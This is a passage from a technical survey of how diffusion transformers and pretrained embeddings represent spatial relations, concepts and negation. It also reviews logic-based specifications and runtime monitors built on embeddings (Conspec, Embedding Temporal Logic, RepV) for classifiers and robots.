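*Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (Wang, Fan and Pan, 2026) traces how diffusion transformers, which use a transformer for denoising, process prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". Wang, Fan and Pan trained small models to draw two objects from these prompts, using three shapes, two colours and eight relations. Some models encoded the prompt with T5, a pretrained language model whose vector for each word depends on the whole sentence. Others gave each word a fixed random vector and added a code for its position in the prompt.

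Without the position code, "red square left of blue circle" and "blue circle left of red square" are the same set of vectors. A model trained without the code matched colours to shapes in about 42% of images and got the relation right in 21%, compared with 86% and 84% with the code. The scores without it are roughly the half and the quarter expected if the model chose at random between two ways to colour the shapes and two ways to place them.

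With random word vectors and the position code, the model relied mainly on two attention heads to draw and place the objects. A "spatial relation head" acts from the first denoising step, before any picture has formed. For "above", its scores rise smoothly towards the top of the image, and it writes a tag at the high-scoring positions. An "object generation head" in a later layer then makes the tagged positions attend to the word for the object's shape. Removing the relation head's access to the relation words lowered relation accuracy from 67% to 33% in this test, and removing the object head's access to the shape words lowered shape accuracy from 90% to 76%. Removing other heads had almost no effect. When Wang and colleagues inserted the relation head's tag artificially, the object head responded to it, which supports the proposed sequence.

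This mechanism seems to replace the relation with statements about regions of the image: the first object goes on the left and the other on the right. That is enough for two objects but not for a row of six, where the second object is left of the third even though both are in the left half.

The model also combines relations by addition, which is adequate for choosing the best position but is not a logical "and". The head's scores for "below and right" are the sum of its scores for "below" and "right", so a position that scores 4 and 0 ties with one that scores 2 and 2, although only the second is both below and to the right.

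### Relations merged into object words

The models with T5 worked differently. Hiding the relation words from the denoising network had little effect on its images, whereas hiding the second shape word reduced shape, binding and relation accuracy by 50%. T5 had already merged the relation into the vector for that shape. Wang and colleagues approximated this vector as a sum:

V ≈ V(second shape) + V(second colour) + V(first shape) + V(relation)

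The sum accounts for 73% of the variation in T5's vectors. Subtracting the part for "lower left" from the vector and adding three times the part for "lower right" moved the objects accordingly, without changing their colours or shapes. The relation therefore has a direction that the network uses.

That direction is sensitive to wording, however. The table gives relation accuracy for the largest models.

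| Form of the prompt | Random word vectors | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| red square is left of blue circle | 84% | 81% |
| red square left of blue circle | 82% | 61% |
| the red square is left of the blue circle | 83% | 53% |
| red square left of the blue circle | 84% | 40% |

With the last form, the T5 model still matched colours to shapes in 93% of images, so the word "the" mainly disrupted the shapes' positions. According to Wang and colleagues, the extra word shifts the vector for "circle", and the denoising network treats this shift as a change of relation. The factuality direction in Gemma 3 failed similarly when a conversation moved the vectors across a fixed boundary.

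Larger models may have a similar weakness. PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained image generator, had more than trivial accuracy for only 8 of 30 object pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the text encoder could be the bottleneck, citing earlier work that found the encoders in leading image generators do not preserve spatial relations well enough. The denoising network receives the prompt only as text vectors, so it cannot recover a relation that the encoder has dropped.

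### Single concepts in text and image vectors

Earlier studies mostly examined single concepts. *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced Conceptor, which breaks down a concept in the image generator Stable Diffusion into a small set of words. This resembles the classical view of concepts, but the words were often not defining properties. Some concepts relied on a mixture of specific examples or on famous artistic styles, and others combined several meanings of a word. A generator that merges two meanings of "crane" could draw something that is neither a bird nor a machine, and a predicate for either meaning would have no clear value for that image.

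In 2024, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, in *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning*, gave concepts a geometric definition. An image with hidden vector Z has a concept to degree b if

a·Z = b

where a is the concept's direction. For a fixed b, the vectors that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space. All images with the same degree of redness lie on one hyperplane, and greater redness corresponds to a parallel one. The predicate "at least this red" is then a half-space, as with a probe.

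In their main theorem, Rajendran and colleagues proved that n + 2 filtered datasets can be enough to determine n such concepts. One dataset might contain mostly red objects, and another mostly large ones. Methods that recover every hidden factor generally need at least one intervention per factor. For 3 concepts among 1,000 hidden factors, that is 5 datasets instead of 1,000 interventions. The theorem assumes that the concepts are linear in the hidden vector. As a check, they examined CLIP's vectors for 3D Shapes, a set of synthetic pictures, and found that the concepts lay approximately on hyperplanes.

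Pictures in 3D Shapes contain a single object, so the result does not address binding. A scene with a red cube and a blue sphere contains the same four concepts (red, blue, cube and sphere) as a scene with a blue cube and a red sphere, so hyperplanes for these concepts cannot distinguish the two.

### Capabilities that prompts do not reveal

A model may have a concept even if it generates a wrong image. In the same year, in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues trained small diffusion models on 2,048 images each of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. They then asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen, to test whether a model can change one concept without changing the others.

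At first, the models generated images close to one of the training classes, such as a large blue circle. Later in training, their outputs shifted rather suddenly towards the right combination. Around that point, intervening on a model's internal representations could already produce small blue circles, although the ordinary prompt could not. Park and colleagues call this a hidden capability.

They also found that a model learns a concept faster if changing it alters the image more. They define the "concept signal" of a concept zᵢ as |∂G/∂zᵢ|, where G is the process that turns concepts into images. Increasing the contrast between red and blue, for example, made the models learn colour sooner. Concept signal can't fully explain the order of learning in larger scenes, though. Wang and colleagues' models learned spatial relations last, after colour, shape and then binding, although swapping two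 objects changes many pixels.

Hidden capabilities make benchmark scores harder to interpret, because a model may represent a combination of concepts that prompts fail to elicit. A successful intervention isn't conclusive either, since it can create a connection that ordinary inputs never use, as with parasite features in language models.

### How a concept settles during denoising

In a language model, a researcher can ask what the vector for "cube" contains once the model has read the prompt. In a diffusion model, the cube itself does not exist until denoising is well under way. Franzese, Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Latent abstractions in generative diffusion models*, describe this process with nonlinear filtering, the mathematics of estimating something hidden from noisy measurements. Franzese and colleagues start from the equation

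Yₜ = Y₀ + ∫₀ᵗ H(Yₛ, X, s) ds + Wₜ

Here Yₜ is the measurement at time t, which corresponds to the partly formed image. X is the latent abstraction that guides the image, H is X's influence at each moment, and Wₜ is accumulated noise.

A simple case shows how this could produce a concept. Let X be +1 if the cube belongs on the left and −1 if it belongs on the right, with equal probability. Let H equal X, and let Y be a single number that starts at 0. When Y reaches 1, the probability of "left" is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. A generator without access to X can use the expected value of X instead, which is then 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. By filtering theory, this gives the same distribution of results as a fixed, hidden X. A push towards "left" tends to increase the evidence for "left", so the process gradually settles on one side.

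The log-odds of "left" in this example are 2Y, so "more likely left than right" is a linear predicate with its threshold at zero, as in Liu and colleagues' theory of language models. Early in denoising, however, this predicate is only a forecast of the finished image. The denoising steps can be modeled as a transition system, but a specification about the finished image requires "left" to hold in the final state, which a correct reading at step 3 does not guarantee.

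The theory does not require X to match human concepts. *Unraveling the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Language and Images via Diffusion Models* looked for structure in X by adding noise to data and denoising it. For simple hierarchical models, it predicted that the resulting changes come in correlated chunks, which become very large near a particular noise level. Changing a general variable near the top of the hierarchy affects many details together, whereas changing a specific one affects only a few. Current diffusion models showed the same pattern in images and text.

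This is evidence for a hierarchy, but the chunks have no names. A verifier needs a hierarchy of categories, in which every dog is an animal. This one could instead relate parts to wholes, such as eyes to a face, and an eye is not a kind of face.

### No single place to look

Older image generators, such as generative adversarial networks, compute the whole image from one vector, so moving that vector in a particular direction can change, say, a black-and-white picture to a coloured one. Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, tested whether diffusion models have anything equivalent. She generated two images in parallel and, at every denoising step, replaced one layer's representation for the first image with the same layer's representation for the second.

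In almost all the models, some layers controlled the image's structure, others its content, and others its colours and surface details. No layer determined the whole image. The locations of these layers differed considerably between models, so a probe from one model may not have a counterpart at the same depth in another.

A predicate for a diffusion model must specify a layer, a denoising step and an image position. A network with 12 layers, 14 steps and an 8 × 8 grid computes 10,752 image vectors for one picture, while a language model with 12 layers computes 120 as it reads a ten-token prompt. Checking "there is a red object" could require combining readings from many positions, and checking "left of" requires knowing which positions belong to which object.

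### Sparse features in image generators

Sparse autoencoders are one way to search these vectors. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) applied them to FLUX.1, a model with 12 billion parameters, and *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) used them to follow concepts across denoising steps. Researchers often train a separate autoencoder for each part of the network, which makes the features hard to compare. *SharedSAE* (2026) instead uses one dictionary for all attention blocks and denoising steps. Even then, the feature that best represents a concept changes from block to block, and style concepts are spread over many features.

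Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, tested whether single features can control an image. They trained 150 sparse autoencoders on two diffusion transformers and used a three-step method to change, for example, a dress to red:

1. For each feature, collect the 64 image patches that activate it most and average their vectors from SigLIP 2, a model that matches images with text.
2. Subtract SigLIP 2's vector for "dress" from its vector for "red dress", and choose the feature whose average is closest to the result.
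3. Add that feature's direction to the image vectors inside the dress, with the prompt and the initial noise unchanged.

They applied this to 1,000 cases, with 100 target concepts in ten contexts each. For comparison, they generated an image with the desired change in its prompt and computed a direction from its internal vectors. In the three settings they tested, the best single-feature method achieved 78–86% of that direction's effect on the target region.

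These figures are encouraging, but they probably overstate how well one feature captures a concept. Xu and colleagues used SigLIP 2 both to select the features and to score the results, and for each edit they chose the strength that scored highest. The edits also changed parts of the image outside the target region, and features with a stronger effect on the target did not consistently preserve the rest of the image better. Editing a feature therefore differs from assigning a value to a program variable, which normally leaves other variables unchanged.

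Accurate reconstruction did not guarantee a useful dictionary. One autoencoder accounted for 99.97% of the variation in the vectors but used only 1.5% of its features. A verifier relying on such a dictionary would have few candidate predicates.

*ESSI* (2026) proposes a stricter test for a feature labelled with a named concept: removing the feature should remove the concept from an image that would have contained it, and inserting the feature should add the concept to an image that would not. *ESSI* reports finding no earlier work on diffusion models that started from a named concept and measured both effects for the same features. Passing both parts of the test would still show only that the feature has a causal role, because a feature could reliably control "red" and also be active on orange objects.

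### Binding, counting and spatial relations

Current image generators do well on simple prompts. GenEval, a benchmark from 2023, has prompts such as "a photo of three apples". *Nucleus-Image* (2026) reports these scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Model | Counting | Position | Binding colours to objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus-Image | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The older FLUX.1 Dev scored only 0.22 for position. But *EPIC* (2026) warns that GenEval is now close to saturated, and that its detector can fail to recognise objects in images from current generators. The benchmark's predicates are learned, so they can be wrong. *SANEval* (2026), a benchmark with about 5,250 prompts, found that scores fell by 43–76% when its detector no longer matched synonyms.

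Large gaps appear on harder prompts. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) contains 801 prompts with strict conditions, such as 23 dice that add up to 131. For most of them, a vision-language model marks the relevant objects in the image and a program checks the result. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the image met every condition.

| System | All prompts | Quantity and precision | Spatial and 3D | Hidden computation |
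|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 17.1 | 11.2 | 38.1 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 13.2 | 18.4 | 6.5 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0 | 24.3 | 12.5 | 55.8 |
| FLUX.2 dev | 3.5 | 1.4 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 40.5 | 40.8 | 26.7 | 58.4 |

Hu and colleagues chose the prompts for their difficulty, so the scores do not measure performance in ordinary use. They also excluded images in which the evaluator could not mark the objects reliably. Having a language model rewrite the prompts greatly improved the results on hidden computation, presumably because it could work out the dice before the image generator started. Rewriting did not help with spatial prompts, so a clearer description was apparently not enough there. The low counting scores are consistent with the weak common direction for "three" in vision encoders.

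GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score when it wrote a program that drew the picture. In such a program, "left of" can be an inequality between two coordinates. A tool could check that inequality without interpreting learned vectors. The program can still contain the wrong inequality, and Astra failed nearly three quarters of the spatial prompts.

### Prompts with "no" and "not"

Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026), in *NegT2IBench*, tested eleven image generators, most of them diffusion models, on prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". An image passed only if it contained the cup. Nine of the eleven did worse on a single negated statement than on a single positive one. FLUX.2-dev's score, for example, fell from 76.3% to 42.6%.

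Colour showed the largest drop, from 85.0% to 31.3% on average. If a model ignored "non-red" and chose one of the benchmark's ten colours at random, its choice would be acceptable nine times in ten. Mentioning red to exclude it therefore seems to make a red cup more likely. Elfatairy and colleagues did not test this directly by including "a cup" as a control prompt. The same problem arises in language models, where later attention layers promote words related to "amphibian" even after "not".

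For depth, negated statements did slightly better (44.0% against 41.7%), largely because of the scoring rule. Two objects at similar depth are neither in front of nor behind each other, so the rule counts "not in front of" as true. More than half of the passes for negated depth came from such cases. The rule is logically correct, but these passes are weak evidence that the model followed the instruction.

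Combining statements made matters worse. With two positive and two negated statements in a prompt, no model got more than 8.4% of images right.

Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, measured how much negating a concept in a prompt suppresses it in the image. They generated pairs of images from prompts with and without the negation, and used three vision models to rate how clearly each image showed the concept, from 0 to 1. Their index is the rating for the positive prompt minus that for the negated one. The three open-weight models scored at most 0.038, while GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image scored about 0.09. Ratings for positive prompts averaged only about 0.64, so even a model that always left out the negated concept would score well below 1.

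The concept was clearly present under both prompts in 8–19% of pairs, and the negation only partly suppressed it in another 9–25%. Most of the other images showed the concept too weakly to classify. Models almost never drew the concept only when the prompt negated it. This is weak evidence that they process "not", since a model that ignored the word would not do this either.

A better text encoder may not be enough to fix this. Elfatairy and colleagues tested an older model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, with an encoder trained to represent negation, and accuracy rose from 14.5% to 14.9%. The two versions used somewhat different settings, so the comparison is only suggestive.

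Many image generators also accept a separate "negative prompt" that lists things to avoid. At each step, the model estimates the noise with the main prompt (p) and with the negative prompt (n), then uses

n + s(p − n)

with s greater than 1, which moves the image away from n. This negates by subtraction, and it never has to interpret the word "not". It can make a weapon less likely, but no value of s guarantees that the finished image satisfies "no weapon".

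### Diffusion models that generate text

Masked diffusion language models start with a sequence of blanks and fill in several tokens at each step, instead of writing from left to right. In *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Svete and Sabharwal (2025) proved what an idealised version can compute. This version selects which blanks to fill and can revise tokens it has already written.

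With a fixed number of steps, such a model cannot recognise every regular language (a set of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise). The standard counterexample is the set of strings of 0s and 1s with an odd number of 1s. If the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the string's length, the model can recognise all regular languages. For a string of eight digits, it can work out whether the number of 1s is odd in each pair, then in each group of four, then in the whole string, which takes three steps. A model that reasons one token at a time cannot use this parallelism.

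The proofs show that some choice of weights would let these models follow a finite transition system quickly, but not that training finds those weights or that a trained model's vectors contain the system's states. The noising-and-denoising experiments on text use trained models and detect hierarchical structure, but they do not identify particular concepts in the vectors.

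## Specifications written over embeddings

Image generators handle negation badly, but a specification can still include it if something outside the model computes it. Several recent systems use embeddings only to decide whether individual predicates are true, then combine the truth values by the ordinary rules of logic. This requires much less of the embedding than a full abstraction would. It leaves open who decides what each predicate means, and whether a tool can prove the finished formula for a whole range of inputs, check it during a single run, or search for behaviour that satisfies it.

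### Conspec and the strength of concepts

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, applied the idea to image classifiers. Their specification language, Conspec, has two kinds of basic statement. "predict(truck)" is true if the classifier labels the image a truck, and "metallic > ears" is true if the image shows the first concept more strongly than the second. Users combine these statements with "and", "or" and "not", which is enough to express a specification such as

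predict(truck) → wheels > ears

A classifier satisfies this on a set of images if the formula is true of every image in the set.

In Conspec, the user must define the strength of each concept by supplying a function that takes an image and returns a number. Mangal and colleagues built these functions with CLIP. For "metallic", they averaged CLIP's vectors for dozens of captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object", and measured the cosine between that average and CLIP's vector for the image.

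Suppose the average for "metallic" is (1, 0) and the average for "ears" is (0.6, 0.8). An image with the vector (3, 1) has a cosine of 0.95 with "metallic" and 0.82 with "ears", so "metallic > ears" is true. Both cosines are divided by the length of the image's vector, so the length doesn't affect the comparison, which reduces to x > 2y for an image vector (x, y). "Metallic > ears" is therefore also a direction with a threshold, but the threshold is always zero, so nobody has to choose it.

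But a comparison cannot express that a concept is absent. A photograph of a lake has neither metal nor ears, yet one of the two will still score higher. Conspec therefore has another predicate, hasCon, which is true of a concept that scores higher than all the others. Taken literally, this would prevent an image from containing two concepts, because each would have to score higher than the other. Mangal and colleagues usually compare a concept only with those irrelevant to the image, so someone has to know in advance which ones are irrelevant.

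### From a ResNet to CLIP

The classifier they examined was a ResNet18, a standard image network, which sorts the pictures in a data set called RIVAL-10 into ten classes. It was right on 96.7% of test images. CLIP's concept vectors do not apply directly to the ResNet's vectors, so Mangal and colleagues fitted a map between the two spaces:

z = Mw + d

Here w is the ResNet's vector for an image, z is an estimate of CLIP's vector for the same image, and M and d are a matrix and a vector fitted on the training images. The map accounted for 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors.

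One of its errors involved a picture of a plane, which CLIP classified correctly but the ResNet classified as a ship. When CLIP received the ResNet's vector through the map, it also classified the picture as a ship. This result is right if the aim is to learn what the ResNet's vector contains, but wrong if the specification is about what the picture shows.

RIVAL-10 has 26,000 images with labels for 18 attributes. Mangal and colleagues counted an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. Trucks have six relevant attributes, including "wheels" and "metallic", and pairing each with the twelve others gives 72 comparisons that should hold for trucks. The ten classes together give 522 comparisons. Most comparisons held for nearly all test images of trucks and cars, both in CLIP and through the map. The main exceptions for trucks involved the attribute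 "text".

To turn these statistics into proofs, Mangal and colleagues used the fact that the last layer of the ResNet is linear. For "predict(truck) → wheels > ears", a solver searches for a vector w that meets three conditions:

- w lies in a chosen region of the ResNet's space.
- The last layer gives "truck" the highest score.
- Mw + d is closer to "ears" than to "wheels".

All three are linear inequalities, so the search takes a few seconds at most. If it finds no such w, the specification holds throughout the region, and if it finds one, that vector is a counterexample.

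Choosing the region was the difficult part. Mangal and colleagues first took all the images that the ResNet labels as trucks, found the smallest and largest value in each of the 512 dimensions, and used the box with those limits. They then tried a box for correctly labelled images only, and finally several small boxes for images that activate similar neurons. The violations became smaller each time, but the specifications held only in small regions. Of the 21 small boxes for trucks and cars, three satisfied every specification, and each of these contained only one image's vector. They also tested CLIP itself as a classifier, and the solver found a counterexample in every case.

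Many of these counterexamples may not correspond to any image. Suppose two trucks have the vectors (1, 3) and (3, 1), and "wheels > ears" holds whenever the two coordinates add up to more than 3. Both trucks pass, but the box around them also contains (1, 1), which fails. The box records only the smallest and largest value of each coordinate, so it loses any pattern within those limits, as the intervals did for the counter. The box can also be too small, because a new truck's vector may lie outside it.

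Mangal and colleagues describe their specifications as explanations that test whether the model predicts "truck" for the right reasons. A proof would show only that every vector in the region that the ResNet labels "truck" lies on the "wheels" side of a boundary. Showing that the last layer uses information about wheels would require an intervention.

### Embedding Temporal Logic

Conspec describes single images, whereas a robot needs specifications about what happens over time. For this purpose, Kapoor, Hammer and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrained Embeddings as a Behavior Specification Mechanism*, introduced Embedding Temporal Logic. Its predicates have the form

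dist(z, target) ≤ ε

where z is the embedding of the robot's current camera image, the target is the embedding of a reference picture, and ε is a threshold. The reference can also be a text. Formulas combine these predicates with "and", "not" and "until". "p until q" means that q holds at some moment and p holds at every moment before it. The operators ◇ and □ follow from these: ◇p is "true until p", and □p is "not ◇ not p".

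Their example is a rescue robot that must find a victim and avoid fire. With thresholds of 0.4 for the victim and 0.3 for the fire, the specification is

◇(dist(z, victim) ≤ 0.4) ∧ □(dist(z, fire) > 0.3)

The logic also gives each formula a score, which is positive when the formula holds and negative when it fails. The score of a predicate is its margin, so a distance of 0.3 from the victim scores 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, "not" changes the sign, ◇ takes the largest score over time and □ the smallest. Here is an invented run of five steps:

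| Step | Distance to victim | Victim score | Distance to fire | Fire score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The ◇ part scores 0.1, from step 3, and the □ part scores 0.05, from step 2, so the whole formula scores 0.05 and the run satisfies it. If the threshold for fire were 0.4 instead of 0.3, step 2 would score −0.05 and the same run would violate the specification.

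The truth values obey all the laws that a proof needs, but the scores do not obey all of them. If p scores 0.1 and q scores 0.05, rewriting p as the equivalent "(p and q) or (p and not q)" lowers its score from 0.1 to 0.05. The sign is still right, but a planner that picks the highest score could choose differently depending on how the same specification is written.

### Planning with embedding formulas

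Kapoor and colleagues used these scores to plan a robot's actions. The planner relies on a world model, a network that predicts the next embedding from recent embeddings and an action. At each step, the planner:

1. samples random sequences of actions,
2. has the world model predict the embeddings that each sequence would lead to,
3. scores each predicted run against the formula,
4. carries out the first action of the best sequence and starts again.

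The test used a simulator of indoor scenes and a world model trained on 10,000 expert runs. The robot had to visit one room, either of two rooms, or two rooms in order. The table gives the scores for three distances: L1 (the sum of the absolute differences between two vectors), L2 (the straight-line distance), and a distance based on the cosine.

| Distance used | One room | Either room | Two rooms in order |
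|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.0031 | 0.0005 | −0.0336 |
| L2 | 0.0008 | 0.0035 | 0.0001 |
| Cosine | 0.0021 | −0.0046 | −0.0274 |

Only planning with L2 distance led to a positive score on all three tasks, and its margin on the hardest one was tiny. The comparison is probably biased in favour of L2, because Kapoor and colleagues computed the final scores with L2 whichever distance the planner used.

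Oddly, the planner failed on "either room" when it used the cosine, though it had reached one of those rooms in the first task and any run that satisfies "visit room 1" also satisfies "visit room 1 or room 2". Kapoor and colleagues suggest that the cosine barely distinguishes slightly different views of a scene and so gives the planner too little guidance. Whatever the cause, the planner can fail to satisfy a formula that the robot could satisfy.

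They also had a robot arm push loose grains into a target arrangement, away from eight other arrangements, or both. These results are harder to judge because the measure was the final distance from the target picture, which ranged from 0.82 to 1.32, and the paper doesn't state what distance counts as success. The grains ended up grouped together even when the formula only listed arrangements to avoid. Kapoor and colleagues take this as a sign that the planner inferred from those arrangements that the grains should not be scattered. However, the paper prints the "avoid" condition as "distance plus ε is greater than 0", which is true of every run. This may be a misprint, since an earlier example has the correct form, but a planner that used the printed version would have received no guidance from it.

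### Calibrating the thresholds

The 2025 paper names the choice of thresholds as an open problem, because an embedding distance of 0.1 has no obvious meaning. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), by the same five researchers, takes up this problem. It uses the logic for monitoring, in which a program checks a formula while the robot is running and raises an alert when the score turns negative. An alert for □ is final because later steps cannot undo a violation, but a negative score for ◇ may mean only that the robot has not arrived yet.

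A predicate can have several targets, and the engineer decides whether the current observation must be close to all of them or to at least one. The targets should be in the same format as the robot's sensor data, so a robot with a camera needs reference pictures. An encoder trained on still images captures visual similarity but not what happened before, whereas a world model's embeddings also reflect past states and actions. Kapoor and colleagues recommend cosine distance for models such as CLIP, which learn by comparing pairs, and L2 distance for models that learn to reconstruct their input, so that the distance measure matches the encoder's training.

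They set the threshold using runs in which they know when the predicate is true. One method tries each distance that occurs in these runs as the threshold and keeps the one with the best F1 score.

The other method, conformal calibration, limits missed detections. For each run, it takes the largest distance at any moment when the predicate is true, since a smaller threshold would miss that moment. Suppose nine runs give

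0.21, 0.24, 0.25, 0.28, 0.30, 0.31, 0.35, 0.38, 0.52

If the engineer accepts a 20% chance of missing something in a new run, the threshold is the kth smallest value, where k = 0.8 × (9 + 1) = 8. This gives a threshold of 0.38. For a 10% chance, k is 9, and a single unusual run raises the threshold to 0.52. A 5% chance would need at least 19 runs.

With the 10% setting, there is at least a 90% chance that the predicate is true at every moment of a new run when it should be. This assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning roughly that all the runs come from the same source and their order doesn't matter. The guarantee does not limit false alarms, and even a threshold so large that the predicate is always true would satisfy it.

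Whether such a threshold is cautious depends on the formula. A generous threshold is safe in □¬near(fire), but in ◇near(victim) it makes the monitor more likely to report that the robot has found the victim when it has not. Negation caused the same problem for the pedestrian probe. A predicate that appears both with and without negation therefore needs two thresholds.

### How well the monitors worked

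Kapoor and colleagues first tested the monitor on a simulated car that drives at constant speed and can only steer. They recorded 100 runs and used 40 for calibration. With the thresholds that maximise F1, the monitor scored 0.85 for reaching a goal and 0.80 for entering a forbidden zone. It also correctly identified whether the car had visited two goals in order in every test run.

They report that the monitor was correct in at least 96% of frames. But judging by the precision and recall figures, the car was at the goal in only about 5% of frames, so a monitor that always output "no" would be correct about 95% of the time.

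Conformal calibration worked as intended for the goal, raising the share of true moments that the monitor detected from 83% to 93%. Precision, the share of detections that were correct, fell from 87% to 79%. For the forbidden zone, where missed detections matter most, the share of true moments detected fell from 94% to 92%.

The next tests used simulated robot arms. The table compares F1 scores with those of two methods that measure how unusual an embedding is relative to embeddings from successful runs.

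| Method | Average | Pick and place | Sorting blocks | Stacking blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding logic, best F1 threshold | 0.817 | 0.961 | 0.593 | 0.897 |
| Embedding logic, conformal threshold | 0.789 | 0.923 | 0.556 | 0.887 |
| logpZO | 0.790 | 0.992 | 0.534 | 0.844 |
| PCA-kmeans | 0.751 | 0.815 | 0.585 | 0.852 |

The logic's advantage is modest, and with the threshold that carries a guarantee, it does no better on average than logpZO. But the logic can express that the robot must grasp a block and then place it, which the other two methods cannot because they only detect that something is unusual. The logic's monitor checked this order correctly in all 24 test runs of the pick-and-place task.

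On recordings of real robots, the monitor averaged 0.81 over five tasks, compared with 0.39 for Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images. Qwen2-VL did slightly better on the longest task, which had four steps (0.585 to 0.531). The comparison is weak evidence about current models, because this version of Qwen2-VL dates from 2024 and has only 2 billion parameters. The monitor got the order of the steps right in four of the five tasks. In the other task, the steps had similar embeddings, and no threshold can separate two concepts that the encoder places in the same region.

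### RepV and rules in ordinary language

Image targets suit requirements about what a camera captures, but many rules are written as sentences. *RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a robot's plans against such rules. A language model writes the plans as short Python programs that call functions like `pedestrian_observed()` and `stop()`.

RepV's training labels come from a model checker. For each rule, there is a temporal-logic formula, and "yield to pedestrians" becomes

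□(pedestrian → ○¬move)

where ○ means "at the next step". (The paper prints the formula without the brackets. By the usual conventions, it would then apply only if a pedestrian were present at every moment.) A converter turns the program into a system of states and transitions, and the model checker determines whether it satisfies the formula. Separately, a second language model, the interpreter, reads the program and the rule, gives its own verdict and explains it.

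Yang and colleagues then embed the program and the explanation as 1,536 numbers and train a small network to compress these to 10. They describe the result as a space in which safe and unsafe plans are separable, but they call a plan "safe" if the interpreter's verdict matches the model checker's, even if both find that it breaks the rule. The space therefore separates right verdicts from wrong ones. For a new plan, RepV keeps the interpreter's verdict if the plan's vector is on the side of the boundary for right verdicts and reverses it otherwise.

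In one example, the rule was "Always avoiding pedestrians", and the plan was to cross an intersection. The interpreter classified the plan as breaking the rule, but its explanation described the rule as partially met. The plan's vector was closer to the centre of the "wrong" cluster (1.10) than to that of the "right" one (1.25), so RepV reversed the verdict. The model checker confirmed that the plan obeyed the rule.

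RepV attached a probability of 97.1% to this correction, which seems high for a vector almost as close to one centre as to the other. The probability is calculated from another 400 plans with known labels, as the share of correct labels among those at least as close to the centre as the new plan. Because this share includes plans much closer to the centre, it can overstate the reliability of a label at the cluster's edge. Suppose 200 plans are close enough to count and 194 of them have the cluster's label, which gives 97%. If the 10 outermost plans include 4 of the 6 exceptions, the share near the new plan's distance is only 60%.

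Yang and colleagues trained RepV on 400 plans with 15 rules for driving and tested it on four kinds of robot, with 40 plans and five rules for each. Its accuracy was at least 95% for a simulated car and a similar ground robot, and at least 90% for a walking robot and a drone. RepV was up to 15 percentage points more accurate than two baselines, one of which asked a language model directly. Some of that advantage may reflect the choice of models, because the language-model baseline used GPT-4.1-nano, while RepV's interpreter in the driving demonstration was the reasoning model o1-mini.

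The driving rules in the test only paraphrased the five formulas that Yang and colleagues had used in training. The walking robot and the drone are better evidence of transfer, because their rules were about obstacles, altitude and landing speed. Yang and colleagues explain the transfer by saying that the space mainly captures how the interpreter reasons, which changes little from one robot to another. This suggests that RepV would need retraining for a different interpreter.

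Every rule in these tests had a formula, because the model checker provided the correct answers. When a formula exists, the model checker gives an exact answer in under 0.1 seconds, while RepV takes about 2.5 seconds and is sometimes wrong. RepV is useful for rules that nobody has formalised, but its accuracy on those is unknown.

Yang and colleagues also used the probabilities to improve the language model that writes the plans. Training it on 150 plans that RepV rated at least 80% likely to obey their rules worked better than training it on 400 unfiltered plans. The resulting plans obeyed the rules 10–20% more often than the baselines' plans, but no individual plan is guaranteed to obey them.

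### Turning formulas into vectors and back

The systems so far put embeddings inside formulas. Candussio, Saveri and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Logic and Learning*, start from formulas and represent each one as a vector. They use signal temporal logic, whose predicates are inequalities on measured quantities and whose operators have time limits. For example,

◇[0,10](T ≥ 25 ∧ □[0,60](T ≥ 22))

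means that within 10 minutes the temperature reaches 25 degrees and then stays at 22 or above for an hour.

The vectors are calculated without training. Each formula has a score on each possible signal, as in Embedding Temporal Logic. The similarity of two formulas is the average product of their scores over many random signals. For example, on three signals whose lowest temperatures are 22, 19 and 25, "always at least 20" scores 2, −1 and 5, and "always at least 21" scores 1, −2 and 4. Their similarity is (2 + 2 + 20)/3 = 8. A formula's vector consists of its similarities to a fixed set of 512 or 1,024 reference formulas.

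Since "not" changes the sign of every score, the vector of "not φ" is exactly the negative of the vector of φ. Chang and colleagues looked for this linear negation in language models and did not find it. By their argument, if negation is linear, "and" cannot be a bilinear operation on the vectors. On each signal, the score of "φ and ψ" is the smaller of the scores of φ and ψ. The averages that make up the two vectors do not generally determine the smaller score, so one has to go back to the formulas.

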